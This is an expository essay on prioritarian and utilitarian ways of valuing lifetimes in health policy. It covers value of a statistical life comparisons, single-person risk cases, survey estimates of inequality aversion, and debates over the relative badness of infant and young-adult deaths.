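Adler and colleagues applied the formulas to the United States. They took incomes at each age for people at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, and assumed everybody stays at the same percentile for life. They adjusted the national survival curve to account for richer people living longer. People in the model spend what they earn each year, and their well-being that year is the logarithm of their income. The prioritarian rules use the logarithm (ε = 1) and an exponent of −1 (ε = 2).

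The study compares these rules with the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the standard measure in cost-benefit analysis. VSL is the rate at which a person would trade income for a lower risk of death. If a woman would pay $500 to cut her risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, her VSL is $5 million. The table's first two columns give results for the American data, and the last two give results the study proves for the model in general.

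| Measure | With age | With lifetime income | With higher past income only | With higher current risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value | Falls | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Ex ante value | Falls | Almost flat at ε = 1, falls at ε = 2 | Falls | Rises |
| Ex post value | Falls | Almost flat at ε = 1, falls at ε = 2 | Falls | Unchanged |
| VSL | Falls after 40; at younger ages it rises for some income groups | Rises steeply | Unchanged | Rises |

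VSL differs most from the other measures in how it varies with income. It is generally more than 20 times as high at the 90th percentile of income as at the 10th, while the same ratio for the utilitarian and prioritarian values is between 0.5 and 3. This is because VSL equals the utilitarian value divided by the expected well-being from an extra dollar. When well-being is the logarithm of income, an extra dollar adds a tenth as much well-being for someone with ten times the income, so that person's VSL is more than ten times as high.

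VSL can also favour older people merely because they currently have more money to spend on safety. Suppose the women of 20 and 60 would gain the same expected well-being from surviving, and both earn twice as much at 60 as at 20. The older woman's VSL would then be about twice as high, but both kinds of prioritarian would favour the younger woman. American agencies avoid such results by using one average VSL for everybody, but according to the study, a single value does not fit any of the four measures, all of which vary with age.

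Adler and colleagues think the results for ε = 1 match the widely held view that the young should have priority and income should make no difference. Income has no effect under the logarithm for the same reason that health weights have none. If every year of a rich man's life is twice as good as the same year of a poor man's, saving the rich man counts twice as much as saving the poor man for a utilitarian, 1.41 times as much under the square root, and half as much with an exponent of −1. A planner who applies an exponent between 0 and 1 to well-being will therefore give the rich some advantage. If the planner applies it to years of life instead, income matters only through its effect on how long people live.

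### One person's gamble

The most discussed objection to ex post evaluation concerns choices that affect only one person. In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) describe a young adult who will soon develop one of two impairments, each equally likely. The slight impairment would make it hard for her to walk more than two kilometres, and the very severe one would leave her bedridden unless others helped her to sit up or moved her in a wheelchair. She must choose now between a treatment that would let her sit up by herself if she develops the very severe impairment and one that would completely cure the slight impairment.

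In surveys, people choosing for themselves tend to be indifferent between the two treatments. But when half of a group will develop each impairment, respondents prefer to help those with the severe one. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think both reactions are right. An ex post prioritarian has to favour the treatment for the severe impairment in both cases, and may do so even if the young adult would slightly prefer the other treatment.

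Otsuka and Voorhoeve object in *Equality versus Priority* that ex post prioritarians treat one person's possible futures as if they were different people's lives. In their example, Cathy has an even chance of becoming disabled. If her parents move to the city, her well-being will be 60 if she is healthy and 39 if she is disabled. In the suburb, it will be 70 or 30. The suburb is better for her in expectation, by 50 to 49.5, but the ex post planner, who adds the square roots of well-being, chooses the city by 13.99 to 13.84. Parents who choose the suburb can tell Cathy, however things turn out, that they did the best they could for her. If they had one healthy child and one disabled child instead, they could not say this to the disabled child, who never had any chance of gaining from the suburb.

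The strength of this objection depends on what the numbers measure. Otsuka and Voorhoeve use a scale built from rational preferences between gambles, so the 50 and the 49.5 already reflect any caution Cathy has. A count of years does not reflect a person's caution. A woman who ranks gambles by the expected square root of her lifetime would rather have 35 certain years than an even chance of 0 or 80. If a planner has to choose for her, ex post evaluation matches her preference, while ex ante evaluation of her expected years overrides it. The objection applies to lifetimes only when the planner is more cautious than the person concerned.

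Algander and Reisner (2016), in *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases*, reply that the argument begs the question because it assumes that we may always do what is best in expectation for a single person, which ex post prioritarians deny. Surveys about people's own treatment show what they think is good for them, not what a third party ought to do. The point about the surveys is fair, but someone who has not already rejected prioritarianism can still find it strange to act against Cathy's interests when nobody else is involved.

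Egalitarians can also have trouble explaining why it matters whether the person who risks a loss is the one who might gain. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, consider two children with poor sight. In one version, Albert might gain full sight or might lose some of the sight he has, and nothing happens to Bob. In the other, Bob has the chance of gaining and Albert has the risk of losing. The possible outcomes are equally unequal in both versions, so an egalitarian who looks only at outcomes cannot explain why the second seems harder to justify. To explain this, egalitarians must also care about inequality in people's chances, or about how strong their competing claims are.

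### Parfit's reply

Parfit answers with the example of Tom, who is equally likely to be at a welfare level of 10 or 80. We can either raise him to 20 if he is at 10, or raise him to 91 if he is at 80. The second option has the larger expected benefit, but Parfit would choose the first. That choice is worse for Tom only "expectably", and if he is in fact badly off, it will be better for him.

Parfit then adds Ted, who will be at 80 if Tom is at 10, and at 10 if Tom is at 80. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that we should now help whoever is at 10. But Tom's chances are the same as before, so Parfit finds it hard to see why Ted's presence should change what we ought to do. Otsuka and Voorhoeve can answer that adding Ted creates a conflict, because benefiting the person at 80 now means passing over somebody at 10. So Parfit's argument will persuade only people who do not already think that such conflicts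 matter in themselves.

Parfit also limits what his view requires. In most of his cases, we must decide for someone whose preferences we don't know, such as an unconscious patient, and many people think we should be more cautious in such cases than the patient would have to be. If the patient is awake and prefers the gamble, Parfit thinks we can respect that choice. This is a good answer for a surgeon, but it is less helpful for a health service that could ask the public what risks they would accept.

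His last reply changes the priority view itself. Suppose Jack, who is 40 and ill, can have a safe treatment and live to 70, or a risky one that gives him an even chance of living to 60 or to 90. In a second version, the risky treatment is equally likely to shorten Jack's life from 70 to 60 or to lengthen Jill's from 70 to 90. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a possible gain just large enough to justify the risk in the first version would be too small in the second. Ex post prioritarians cannot accept this, because they give the possible gains and losses the same weights in both versions.

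Parfit proposes giving priority both to people who will be worse off and to people with worse *prospects*. In the first version, the risky treatment gives Jack a life expectancy of 75 and Jill one of 70. In the second, it gives Jack 65 and Jill 80. The total is 145 in both, but Jack's prospect is worse in the second, so we have less reason to take the risk. The table shows how many years beyond 70 would justify an equal risk of losing ten. For the last row, the planner adds the ex ante and ex post scores.

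| Rule, with γ = 0.5 for the prioritarian ones | Jack has the possible gain | Jill has the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up years | 10 | 10 |
| Ex ante | 10 | 10.4 |
| Ex post | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Ex ante and ex post together | 10.4 | 10.6 |

The hybrid requires a larger gain when it would go to Jill, but only about ten weeks larger. Someone who thinks it matters a great deal whether gains and losses fall on the same person will want a bigger difference.

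Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider the hybrid more plausible than either of its parts, but they still have two objections. First, it can go against the interests of the only person affected, as the 10.4 in the first column shows, since Jack would gain on average from anything over 10. Second, it treats a case in which two children will either both be disabled or both be healthy the same as a case in which exactly one will be disabled, as long as each child's own chances are the same. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the second case is different because the children's interests will conflict. Parfit, who did not think people's claims depend on how they compare with others, could accept that result. But he left open how to weight prospects against outcomes, so a planner who adopts the hybrid has to choose that balance as well as an exponent.

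## Survey evidence on the size of the exponent

Every rule so far leaves the exponent to the planner's judgement. Health economists have tried to base it on the public's judgement by asking people to divide health between individuals or groups and calculating the exponent their answers imply. They usually report the result as inequality aversion, ε = 1 − γ, so the square root corresponds to ε = 0.5.

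### From an answer to an exponent

Suppose a respondent has 130 units of treatment to share between Rosa and Sam. Each unit gives Rosa one healthy year but Sam only half a year. The respondent gives Rosa 50 units and Sam 80, so she lives for 50 healthy years and he lives for 40.

Moving one more unit from Sam to Rosa would add a year to her life and take half a year from his. If the respondent thinks the chosen split is the best one, a very small move of this kind must make things neither better nor worse, so time for Sam must count twice as much as time for Rosa. Under a power function, the relative weight of his time is (50/40)^ε. Therefore

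(50/40)^ε = 2, so ε = log 2/log 1.25 = 3.1.

In terms of the exponent, γ is −2.1. The table shows how people with other values of ε would share the same 130 units.

| ε | Units for Rosa | Units for Sam | Rosa's years | Sam's years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 0 | 130 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 86.7 | 43.3 | 86.7 | 21.7 |
| 1 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 32.5 |
| 3.1 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| No upper limit | 43.3 | 86.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

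Someone with an ε of 1 splits the units equally. Someone with a lower ε gives more units to Rosa because she benefits more from them, and someone with a higher ε gives more to Sam because he benefits less.

Another common method is the *benefit trade-off*, in which respondents choose between two programmes. *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (Robson, Harlass and Brück, 2026) reports a Dutch survey in which one group can expect 74 QALYs over a lifetime and the other 62. Programme A raises these figures to 81 and 65. Programme B always raises the better-off group to 77, but the worse-off group's total falls by one QALY with each question, from 70 in the first to 64 in the seventh. If a respondent chooses B when it gives the worse-off group 67 but A when it gives them 66, the researchers assume she would be indifferent at 66.5. She would then give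 up 4 QALYs for the better-off group to gain 1.5 for the worse-off group. The value of ε that makes 81 and 65 exactly as good as 77 and 66.5 is 5.36.

These questions measure low values of ε only coarsely. Anyone with an ε between 0 and about 1.67 would choose B in the first two questions and A in the other five, so the survey cannot distinguish someone who favours the square root from someone who favours the logarithm.

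### What respondents chose

In *Aversion to Health Inequality* (2023; *Journal of Health Economics*, 2024), Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti used a task like the one with Rosa and Sam, but with three hypothetical people. They asked 337 people in the UK to divide a budget among the three over ten rounds, varying how much each recipient would benefit, and then found the ε that best fitted each participant's choices, allowing for mistakes. The median ε was 3.17. A tenth of participants had values below 0.73, and a tenth had values above 104.

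Hansen and colleagues note that fewer than 19% of the estimates lie between 0 and 1. Most participants are therefore outside the range that the power theorem allows once the model includes lifetimes of zero.

Few estimates are below 1 because only about 15% of participants gave more resources to people who would benefit more from them. About half gave these people fewer resources but still left them with more health than the others, and 28% tried to give everyone the same amount of health.

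The design may have pushed the estimates up. Each unit of resources helped a given recipient as much as the last, so a participant who wanted the highest total had to give everything to one person and leave the other two with no healthy years, which nobody did. If extra resources had helped less and less, as they often do in medicine, participants could have reduced inequality while giving up less total health. Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti accept that their simpler task may have made people look more averse to inequality than they are.

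When they fitted a single ε to everyone's choices, they got only 1.39. The difference between this figure and the median can change a decision. They simulated two policies, one with an average of 68.9 QALYs and the other with a slightly lower average of 68.5 but less inequality. The first policy is better under the pooled estimate, but 51% of participants would favour the second, judging by the ε estimated for each of them.

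A median can also hide a split between respondents. *Inequality aversion in income, health, and income-related health*, by Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei, found two clusters of respondents in Ontario. Nearly half showed very little aversion to health inequality, and another 48% had an ε above 3. The median was between 1 and 1.5, but very few respondents were in that range.

The main analysis of the Dutch survey includes only the 472 of 1,101 participants who passed checks on comprehension and consistency. Their median ε was 5.36. About 8% chose whatever produced the most health, and 73% were willing to give up some health for a more equal distribution without going to extremes.

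Another 14% chose Programme B in the sixth question, even though it leaves the worse-off group at 65, the same as Programme A, and the better-off group at 77 instead of 81. No value of ε can represent this choice, which is levelling down in Parfit's sense. Some of these respondents also chose B in the last question, where it leaves both groups worse off. That answer was much rarer among respondents who understood the task well. It made up 20% of the answers the researchers could classify in the lowest-quality group and 5% in the highest, so many people who appear to favour levelling down may have been confused.

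Surveys in other countries have produced even higher figures. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, found a median of 10.95 among 244 people. The median in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* was 9.1, from 440 usable responses. Robson, Harlass and Brück also list medians of 3.52 in Norway, 13.9 in Japan and 27.16 in Australia. In Canada, the median respondent's answers were too egalitarian to be represented by any value of ε.

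### What the estimates mean as weights

The next table shows the weight that some of these estimates imply for giving a little more time to the shorter-lived of two people, relative to giving the same amount to the longer-lived one. The weight is the longer lifetime divided by the shorter, all raised to the power ε.

| ε | 62 and 74 years | 40 and 80 years | 10 and 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (square root) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
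| 1 (logarithm) | 1.2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1.39 (UK, pooled) | 1.3 | 2.6 | 12 |
| 3.17 (UK, median) | 1.8 | 9 | 293 |
| 5.36 (Netherlands) | 2.6 | 41 | about 15,000 |
| 10.95 (England) | 6.9 | about 2,000 | about 330 million |

The first column has the same baseline levels as the Dutch survey, and the Dutch weight of 2.6 seems moderate there. The same ε would make an extra week for a girl who would die at 10 worth as much as nearly three extra centuries for a man who would die at 60. This figure comes from extending a curve fitted to answers about groups at 62 and 74 to lifetimes outside the survey, and no respondent said anything like it.

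These extrapolations depend heavily on the choice of function. Robson, Asaria and colleagues also fitted the Kolm–Pollak function to the English answers and got a β of 0.15. At 62 and 74 years this gives a weight of about 6, close to the power function's 6.9. For the girl and the man, it gives about 1,800, while the power function gives 330 million. A benefit trade-off cannot show which function is right, because researchers have to choose one before they can calculate its parameter.

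### Why smaller gaps give higher estimates

Ottersen and colleagues asked about a much wider range of lifetimes. In 2008 they sent a questionnaire to a class of about 200 medical and dental students in Bergen, and 96 replied. It described a society of five groups of equal size, with 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70 lifetime QALYs. One treatment would give 10 more QALYs to each person in the group with 70. For each of the other groups, the students stated how many QALYs a treatment would have to provide to be equally important.

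For the group with 10 QALYs, the median answer was about 3, so a QALY for them counted 3.3 times as much as one for the group with 70. The weights for the groups with 25, 40 and 55 were 2.5, 1.7 and 1.3. The four weights correspond to an ε of roughly 0.6 for the group with 10 and between 0.9 and 1.1 for the other three. Most of these median answers therefore fit a power function with an exponent between 0 and 1, unlike those from the later surveys.

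The students were a small and unusual sample, and only 66 gave answers consistent enough for the calculation. But there is another reason to expect a lower figure. In *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, McNamara, Holmes and colleagues (2019) reviewed 15 British studies, including surveys with both narrow and wide gaps. In one, Dolan and Tsuchiya asked respondents to compare social classes with life expectancies of 73 and 78. In another, Petrou and colleagues asked respondents to compare five extra years for people who would die at 60 with five for people who would die at 80. The table compares these with the surveys described above, with ε calculated from the reported weight where the researchers did not report it.

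| Survey | Levels compared | Weight for the lower level | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolan and Tsuchiya | 73 and 78 | 6.8 | 28.9 |
| Robson, Asaria and colleagues | 62 and 74 | 6.9 | 10.95 |
| Robson, Harlass and Brück | 62 and 74 | 2.6 | 5.36 |
| Petrou and colleagues | 60 and 80 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Ottersen and colleagues | 40 and 70 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Ottersen and colleagues | 10 and 70 | 3.3 | 0.6 |

Respondents in the first two surveys gave the worse-off group nearly the same weight, although the gap was 5 years in one and 12 in the other. The English respondents' ε of 10.95 in the second survey would imply a weight of about 2 for life expectancies of 73 and 78. People may be reacting mainly to one group being worse off, and much less to how far behind it is. If so, a narrow gap produces a huge ε, because only a very steep curve can give such different weights to such similar lifetimes.

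The surveys also differ in their samples and questions, so the table does not prove this. Still, the Norwegian sample shows a similar pattern. An ε of 0.9, which fits the students' answers about the middle groups, would give the group with 10 QALYs a weight of 5.8, well above the 3.3 the students chose. This difference also reflects disagreement about whether people with very few QALYs should come first, which is connected to how people feel about saving infants and young adults. A planner who needs an exponent for whole lifetimes should therefore prefer estimates from wide gaps, and not use one based on 62 and 74 to decide about children.

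Ottersen and colleagues warn that their weights may not apply to a gain of a single QALY. They offered at least 10 QALYs to one group in every question so that respondents would take the benefits seriously, and people may think that a benefit has to pass some threshold before it is worth much.

### Income, responsibility and wording

Many surveys describe the two groups as rich and poor. A respondent who favours the poor group may be compensating it for poverty as well as for shorter lives, and an ε fitted to the answer will reflect both motives. McNamara and colleagues found higher inequality aversion in studies that named social or income groups than in those that used neutral labels.

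Labels may explain less of this difference than they seem to. The Dutch respondents answered the same questions with neutral labels and then with "richest fifth" and "poorest fifth", and their median ε was 5.36 both times. But they always saw the neutral version first, so some may have repeated their earlier answers. When Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti assigned incomes to the three people at random, the median ε rose only from 3.17 to 3.50. About 23% of participants gave significantly more health to the poorest person, 5% gave more to the richest, and the rest showed no clear preference. Telling participants that low income had *caused* somebody to benefit less from treatment made no difference on average.

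People also seem less willing to favour the poor when choosing between individual patients. In a Leicester study described by McNamara and colleagues, respondents considered a rich and a poor patient with the same disease, and were told that the poor patient had a much shorter life expectancy. Only 8% would give the poor patient priority, and the other 92% would treat the two equally. The respondents may have been thinking about equal rights to treatment, which ε cannot capture.

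Responsibility raises a similar problem. *Responsibility-sensitive welfare weights for health* (2025) reports a later experiment in which 569 people in the UK divided resources between hypothetical people whose sex, income and smoking habits they knew. The researchers also asked how responsible people are for their incomes and for smoking, and used the answers to estimate separate weights. Under a power function of healthy years, a smoker and a non-smoker who would live equally long have the same priority. If the public would give them different priority, no exponent will reproduce its view, and a planner would need additional weights unrelated to how badly off people are.

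Some respondents also care whether a low QALY total comes from a short life or from poor health. In several of the British studies, people gave priority to those who would lose years of life but little or none to those who would live as long as others in worse health. This supports applying the curve to years rather than to QALYs, although it could also mean that respondents find it hard to imagine decades of poor health.

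The method also makes a large difference when the subject is income instead of health. According to *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?*, experiments that ask how much money people would accept losing in a transfer from rich to poor suggest values of ε near zero. Asking people to choose between whole income distributions, for instance by imagining a grandchild who will live in one of them, produces much higher values.

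### Should public opinion settle the exponent?

One argument for following the public is that a health service spends public money and has no neutral option. An agency that adds up QALYs without weighting them is using an ε of zero, and McNamara and colleagues argue that an agency that says nothing about inequality is in effect endorsing that value. Hardly any respondents support it. None of the 337 UK participants maximised total health, and only two of the Norwegian students did. Philosophical arguments offer little alternative, since they support a concave curve but do not establish how steep it should be.

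Prioritarianism is a claim about how much benefits matter morally, and a majority can be wrong about that. Few people would want the health service to adopt every preference that surveys uncover. In the Dutch survey, nearly 18% of respondents gave extra weight to the rich, and a planner who ignores them is relying on moral argument to decide which opinions count. Ottersen and colleagues suggest using moral argument to establish that the worse off should have priority, and public opinion to help decide how much. This is reasonable, but it means a survey cannot be evidence for prioritarianism itself.

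Using surveys to estimate the exponent also assumes that people have settled views. A fifth of the Norwegian students changed their ranking of the five groups when asked the same question again at the end of the questionnaire. At a meeting of 26 members of the public that NICE organised, 60% wanted to focus resources on the most disadvantaged, but 83% agreed with concentrating them wherever they would do the most good for the whole population. Excluding unreliable answers helps with confusion, but the Dutch respondents who failed the checks were more often old, poor or less educated, so the remaining sample under-represents some of the people whose priority is in question. The researchers reweighted it by age, sex and education, but this cannot correct for opinions that differ for other reasons.

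Hansen and colleagues propose public deliberation as well as further surveys. Discussion might produce more considered answers than a 13-minute questionnaire. McNamara and colleagues would like a body such as NICE to set a standard value, perhaps with the help of a citizens' panel. They would also like analysts to report how their results change with other values.

Reporting a range is useful when every plausible value leads to the same decision, but often the values lead to different ones. Robson, Harlass and Brück give an example in which half the population has 62 QALYs and half has 74, and a planner can add one QALY to each of the shorter lives or two to each of the longer ones. Adding to the shorter lives is better if ε is above about 3.8. A planner who used the Dutch median would therefore add to the shorter lives, while one who used the UK median of 3.17, or any exponent between 0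 and 1, would add to the longer ones.

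## Infants, adolescents and very short lives

Suppose a hospital can save either a newborn girl or a woman of 20, and whoever it saves will live to 80 in full health. If the evaluator sums the square roots of years lived, saving the newborn adds √80, or 8.94, while saving the woman adds √80 − √20, or 4.47, so saving the newborn counts twice as much. If the evaluator sums the years themselves, saving the newborn counts 1.33 times as much, because she gains 80 years and the woman gains 60. The ratio is 1.49 when the exponent γ is 0.8 and 4.1 when it is 0.2.

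Concavity increases the newborn's priority but does not create it. If the hospital saves the newborn, the two people live for 80 and 20 years. If it saves the woman, they live for 80 and 0 years. Under anonymity it makes no difference who has which lifetime, so the outcomes differ only in whether the shorter life lasts 20 years or none. Anyone who accepts anonymity and thinks that more healthy life is better must therefore favour saving the newborn, whichever transformation they use, and even if they don't add up welfare across people. Many people still think that the hospital should save the woman. To defend this, they have to explain why lifetimes alone are not enough to compare the two outcomes.

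### Time-relative interests

The most developed explanation is in the philosopher Jeff McMahan's *Early Death and Later Suffering*. It starts from the usual view, which he calls the Life Comparative Account, that a death is bad for someone to the extent that the longer life would have been better than the shorter one. On this account, the worst time to die is immediately after we begin to exist. McMahan thinks we begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, some 22 to 28 weeks after conception, and he finds it hard to believe that a fetus of 28 weeks loses more by dying than a teenager does. Counting lifetimes from birth hides this result, but he considers birth a morally arbitrary starting point. If we counted from 28 weeks, saving such a fetus would count 1.15 times as much as saving a 10-year-old when we add up years, and about 1.55 times as much when we add up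 the square roots of lifetimes.

McMahan's alternative is the *Time-Relative Interest Account*. It builds on Parfit's argument that it is rational to care about our own future because memories, beliefs, desires and character will link us to our later selves, not because we will be the same individual. On McMahan's account, the misfortune of death depends on how much good life the victim loses and how strongly the victim would have been linked to that life. A newborn loses a great deal but has almost no such links. Millum (2015), in *Age and Death*, quotes McMahan's earlier description of the infant as "almost completely severed psychologically from itself" as it would later have been.

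A planner could try to express this by multiplying each person's gain by a number between 0 and 1 that represents the strength of the links. Suppose the woman's number is 1. If the planner adds up years, she comes first when the newborn's number is below 0.75. Under the square root, the newborn's number has to be below 0.5, and at γ = 0.2 it has to be below 0.24. The more concave the function is, the weaker the newborn's links to its future must be before the woman comes first.

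One of McMahan's own cases is hard for the account to explain. We can save a fetus only by a treatment that will make it suffer moderately for a few weeks. It will then live for some years in a neutral state, and after that for many happy years. The fetus has almost no present interest in that distant happiness, so the account implies that the immediate suffering should outweigh it and we should not treat the fetus. Yet McMahan suspects that most people would. If the fetus's future interests can justify the treatment, a newborn's future interests should also count in favour of saving it. McMahan suggests that future interests in avoiding suffering may give us reasons now while future interests in benefits do not, but he acknowledges that this case is evidence against the suggestion.

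John Broome objects that dying as an infant would have been a great loss from his present point of view. McMahan answers that nobody can ever have been wronged in this respect, because if the infant had died, no later Broome would have existed to regret it. The reply is correct, but it applies equally to a child who dies at 5, whose adult self will never exist either. Broome himself offers a different defence of the common intuition in *The Badness of Dying Early*.

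### A cycle of choices

Campbell (2019) raises a more serious difficulty for a planner in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death*. Two newborns, Alex and Ben, have a fatal disease, and we can deliver only one of three medicines.

| Medicine | Alex dies at | Ben dies at | Sum of years | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 80 | 80 | 8.94 |
| Y | 30 | 80 | 110 | 14.42 |
| Z | 70 | 0 | 70 | 8.37 |

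Both sums rank Y first, X second and Z third. Someone may think, however, that saving a young adult from death is more important than saving a newborn, even if the newborn would gain twice as many years. They would choose Y over X because it gives Alex 30 years and takes nothing from Ben. They would choose Z over Y because it saves Alex from dying at 30, although Ben loses 80 years and Alex gains only 40. They would choose X over Z because 80 years for one newborn are better than 70 for another. These preferences form a cycle. Multiplying newborns' gains by a factor for their psychological links produces the same cycle whenever the factor is below 0.5 for a planner who adds up years, or below 0.32 for one who adds up their square roots.

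Campbell would give up the priority for young adults, since the other judgements are harder to deny. McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* keeps all the judgements and accepts the cycle. On his view, dying at the very beginning of life is much like never having existed. Alex's 30 years are purely a gain compared with X, where he has almost no life, but they mean an early death compared with Z. The 30 years can therefore have a different moral weight in each comparison, which McMahan does not consider irrational.

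McMahan favours Y when all three medicines are available, but he would choose Z if only Y and Z were available. Adding X, under which Alex dies at once, therefore changes his choice between the other two. Campbell imagines us taking Z out of storage, hearing that X is now available, and putting Z back to deliver Y instead. This seems irrational, because nobody wants X.

McMahan's explanation is ingenious and may well describe how many people think about abortion and infant death, but it is much less useful to a health service. His judgements form a cycle, so no social evaluation function can represent them, whatever its shape. If one number is higher than a second, and the second is higher than a third, the third cannot be higher than the first. His comparison with never existing is also most persuasive for a barely conscious fetus, the case he mainly uses, and less so for a baby whose parents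 have already named her.

### The complete lives system

*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) presents a similar ranking, derived differently. Its *complete lives system* is designed for treatments that remain scarce, such as donor organs and vaccines. The system combines priority for the young with prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries between roughly equal candidates and, in a public health emergency, priority for people who can help save others. People between about 15 and 40 have the best chance of treatment, and the chance falls towards both ends of life.

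Persad and colleagues accept that those who die with the fewest years are worst off, but they think it a mistake to give most of a scarce resource to infants. They judge the death of a 20-year-old woman worse than that of a 2-month-old girl, whereas the square root would make the girl's death 1.9 times as bad as the woman's. Among their reasons are that adolescents have received years of education and parental care, which an early death would waste, and that they have formed long-term plans that only a complete life can fulfil. To avoid favouring the wealthy, they count the investment that people of a given age are entitled to have received, even if they did not receive it. In *Standing By Our Principles* (2010), they note that their critics Kerstein and Bognar also put adolescents before infants, though on a different basis.

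If wasted investment made the woman worse off than someone who had never received any, it would have been better for her to die at birth than at 20, which hardly anyone would accept. Millum makes the same point about money in *Putting a Number on the Harm of Death*. Apart from the disappointment, a person who loses everything in the stock market is no worse off than a person who never had anything to invest. He answers the argument about plans in a similar way. If a life is better for having a coherent story, someone who dies before the story starts is at least as badly off in this respect as someone whose story is interrupted. And if an interrupted story is worse than none, we still need a reason to think an infant's story has not started, since many adopted people, for instance, regard the circumstances of their adoption as an important part of their lives.

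Millum, like McMahan, thinks that the loss of future life matters more as a child develops, so he does not conclude that a newborn's death is the worst. But he expects nearly all of this development to happen early, and he proposes that each lost year should count almost fully by 18 to 24 months and completely by age 5. Five-year-olds know that they have a past and a future, form close friendships and may fear death. To place the worst age to die in adolescence, we would have to give great weight to abilities that a 5-year-old lacks, and Millum worries that this would be snobbery by academics who write books and plan careers. He does not think it much worse for a busy intellectual to die than for an unemployed "couch potato". McMahan has conceded that the worst age to die may come before adolescence.

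The disagreement matters in practice because so many children die young. In sub-Saharan Africa in 2010, according to figures Millum cites, nearly 800,000 newborns died in their first week, about 2 million children died in their first year, and another 1.2 million died in the following four years. A funder who counts a newborn's death as twice as bad as a young adult's may choose a maternity programme, while one who counts the young adult's death as twice as bad may choose HIV treatment.

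### Surveys on saving people of different ages

Public opinion is consistent with the power function for old people, but not clearly for infants. Lewis and Charny asked people to choose between two patients who differed only in age. The table shows their results, as Davies reports them, and the relative value of saving the younger patient if the survivor would live to 80.

| Ages | Answers | Found the choice easy | Ratio, adding up years | Ratio, square root |
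|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 70 | 94% chose the 5-year-old | 74% | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| 35 and 60 | 80% chose the 35-year-old | 40% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 and 8 | Slight preference for the 8-year-old; 54% did not answer | 8% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and Justin Landy looked more closely at childhood in *Valuing different human lives*. Landy told Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, that most people value children more than adults but older children more than younger ones, with a peak between ages 9 and 12. Age had a much smaller effect when participants judged whom not to harm or kill. They may therefore have ranked infants lower for rescue while still thinking that infants have the same right as anyone else not to be killed.

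IDinsight's *High Level Results Summary* (2018) reports a survey of potential aid recipients. Of 148 parents asked to value their own child's life at different ages, 43% gave the highest value to the child at 12 and only 7.5% to the child under 5. Of the 34 people who chose between programmes that would each save 100 lives, 53% preferred saving people aged 10 to 20 to saving children under 5, but this sample is too small to show which option a majority would prefer.

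Reviews of the wider literature find a less regular pattern. *Systematic review of the relative social value of child and adult health* (Peasgood, Howell, Raghunandan and colleagues, 2024) covers 88 studies, including 29 in which respondents chose between treatments that differed in several ways. *Methodological challenges surrounding QALY estimation for paediatric economic evaluation* finds some evidence in surveys of this general kind that the value of a health gain rises with age and then falls.

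A later Australian survey avoided some of the difficulties by varying only age. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol for a mixed methods Person Trade Off* (Peasgood, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. The survey used person trade-offs between a group of children or young people, from newborns to 24-year-olds, and a group of adults aged 40 or 55. Some questions concerned pain, mobility or mental health, and others concerned an extra two or five years of life.

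Peasgood and colleagues reported in 2025 that respondents on average favoured children older than 4, while the weights for younger children depended on the type of health gain. Respondents strongly supported relieving children's pain, with weights of 1.2 or more. Opinions were polarised, and many respondents opposed age weights when asked about them directly. By comparison, under a square-root transformation, two extra years for a 5-year-old who would otherwise die count 2.6 times as much as two extra years for a 40-year-old, and two extra years for a newborn count nine times as much as for the 40-year-old.

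None of this is good evidence for a concave function. In Lewis and Charny's first two questions, a respondent who just added up years would also have chosen the younger patient. *Who would you save?* put similar choices to 253 children aged 5 to 10 and to their mothers. It found that the children's preference for saving younger people increased with age, plausibly because they were learning that old people have less time left. The answers about infants also don't show that an infant loses less by dying, because respondents may be thinking of a 10-year-old's friends and classmates, who would grieve too. A prioritarian can count that grief as a loss to the friends and classmates without giving the infant's life a lower value.

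### Nine lives of one year

The power function is harder to defend when the newborns saved would live only briefly than when they would live full lives. Suppose ten babies will die at birth, and a hospital can either give nine of them one year each or give the tenth 80 years. Under the square root, the nine short lives add 9 to the score and the long life adds 8.94, so a total of nine years of life ranks above 80. In general, it takes more than 80^γ one-year lives to outweigh one life of 80 years, or 34 at γ = 0.8 and only three at γ = 0.2. If each short life lasts a single day, 171 of them outweigh the 80-year life under the square root, though together they amount to less than six months.

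Addition may seem to be the problem, because if a one-year life adds anything to the sum, enough of them will outweigh any long life. Someone who adds up untransformed years will prefer 81 one-year lives to one 80-year life. Persad and colleagues doubt that this kind of sum captures what matters, because a few years for many people differ morally from many years for a few, and because gains of a few weeks may be too small to weigh against large ones. Mæstad and Norheim, whom the Australian protocol cites, raise the same doubt about surveys that trade numbers of patients against one another.

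A prioritarian who gives up adding welfare across people still faces the problem. Suppose one person lives for 80 years and 79 babies die at birth. Moving one year from the long life to each baby in turn produces 80 lives of one year. Every step is a Pigou–Dalton transfer, so the result must be better than the starting point, even though nothing has been summed. Leximin, which never adds, is even more extreme, since it prefers just two one-year lives to one life of 80 years and one death at birth.

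Addition therefore explains why some number of short lives is always enough, the Pigou–Dalton principle keeps that number at 80 or below, and the power form determines how far below 80 it falls. To avoid every result of this kind, a prioritarian must deny that it is always an improvement to take a year from a long life and give it to a dying newborn.

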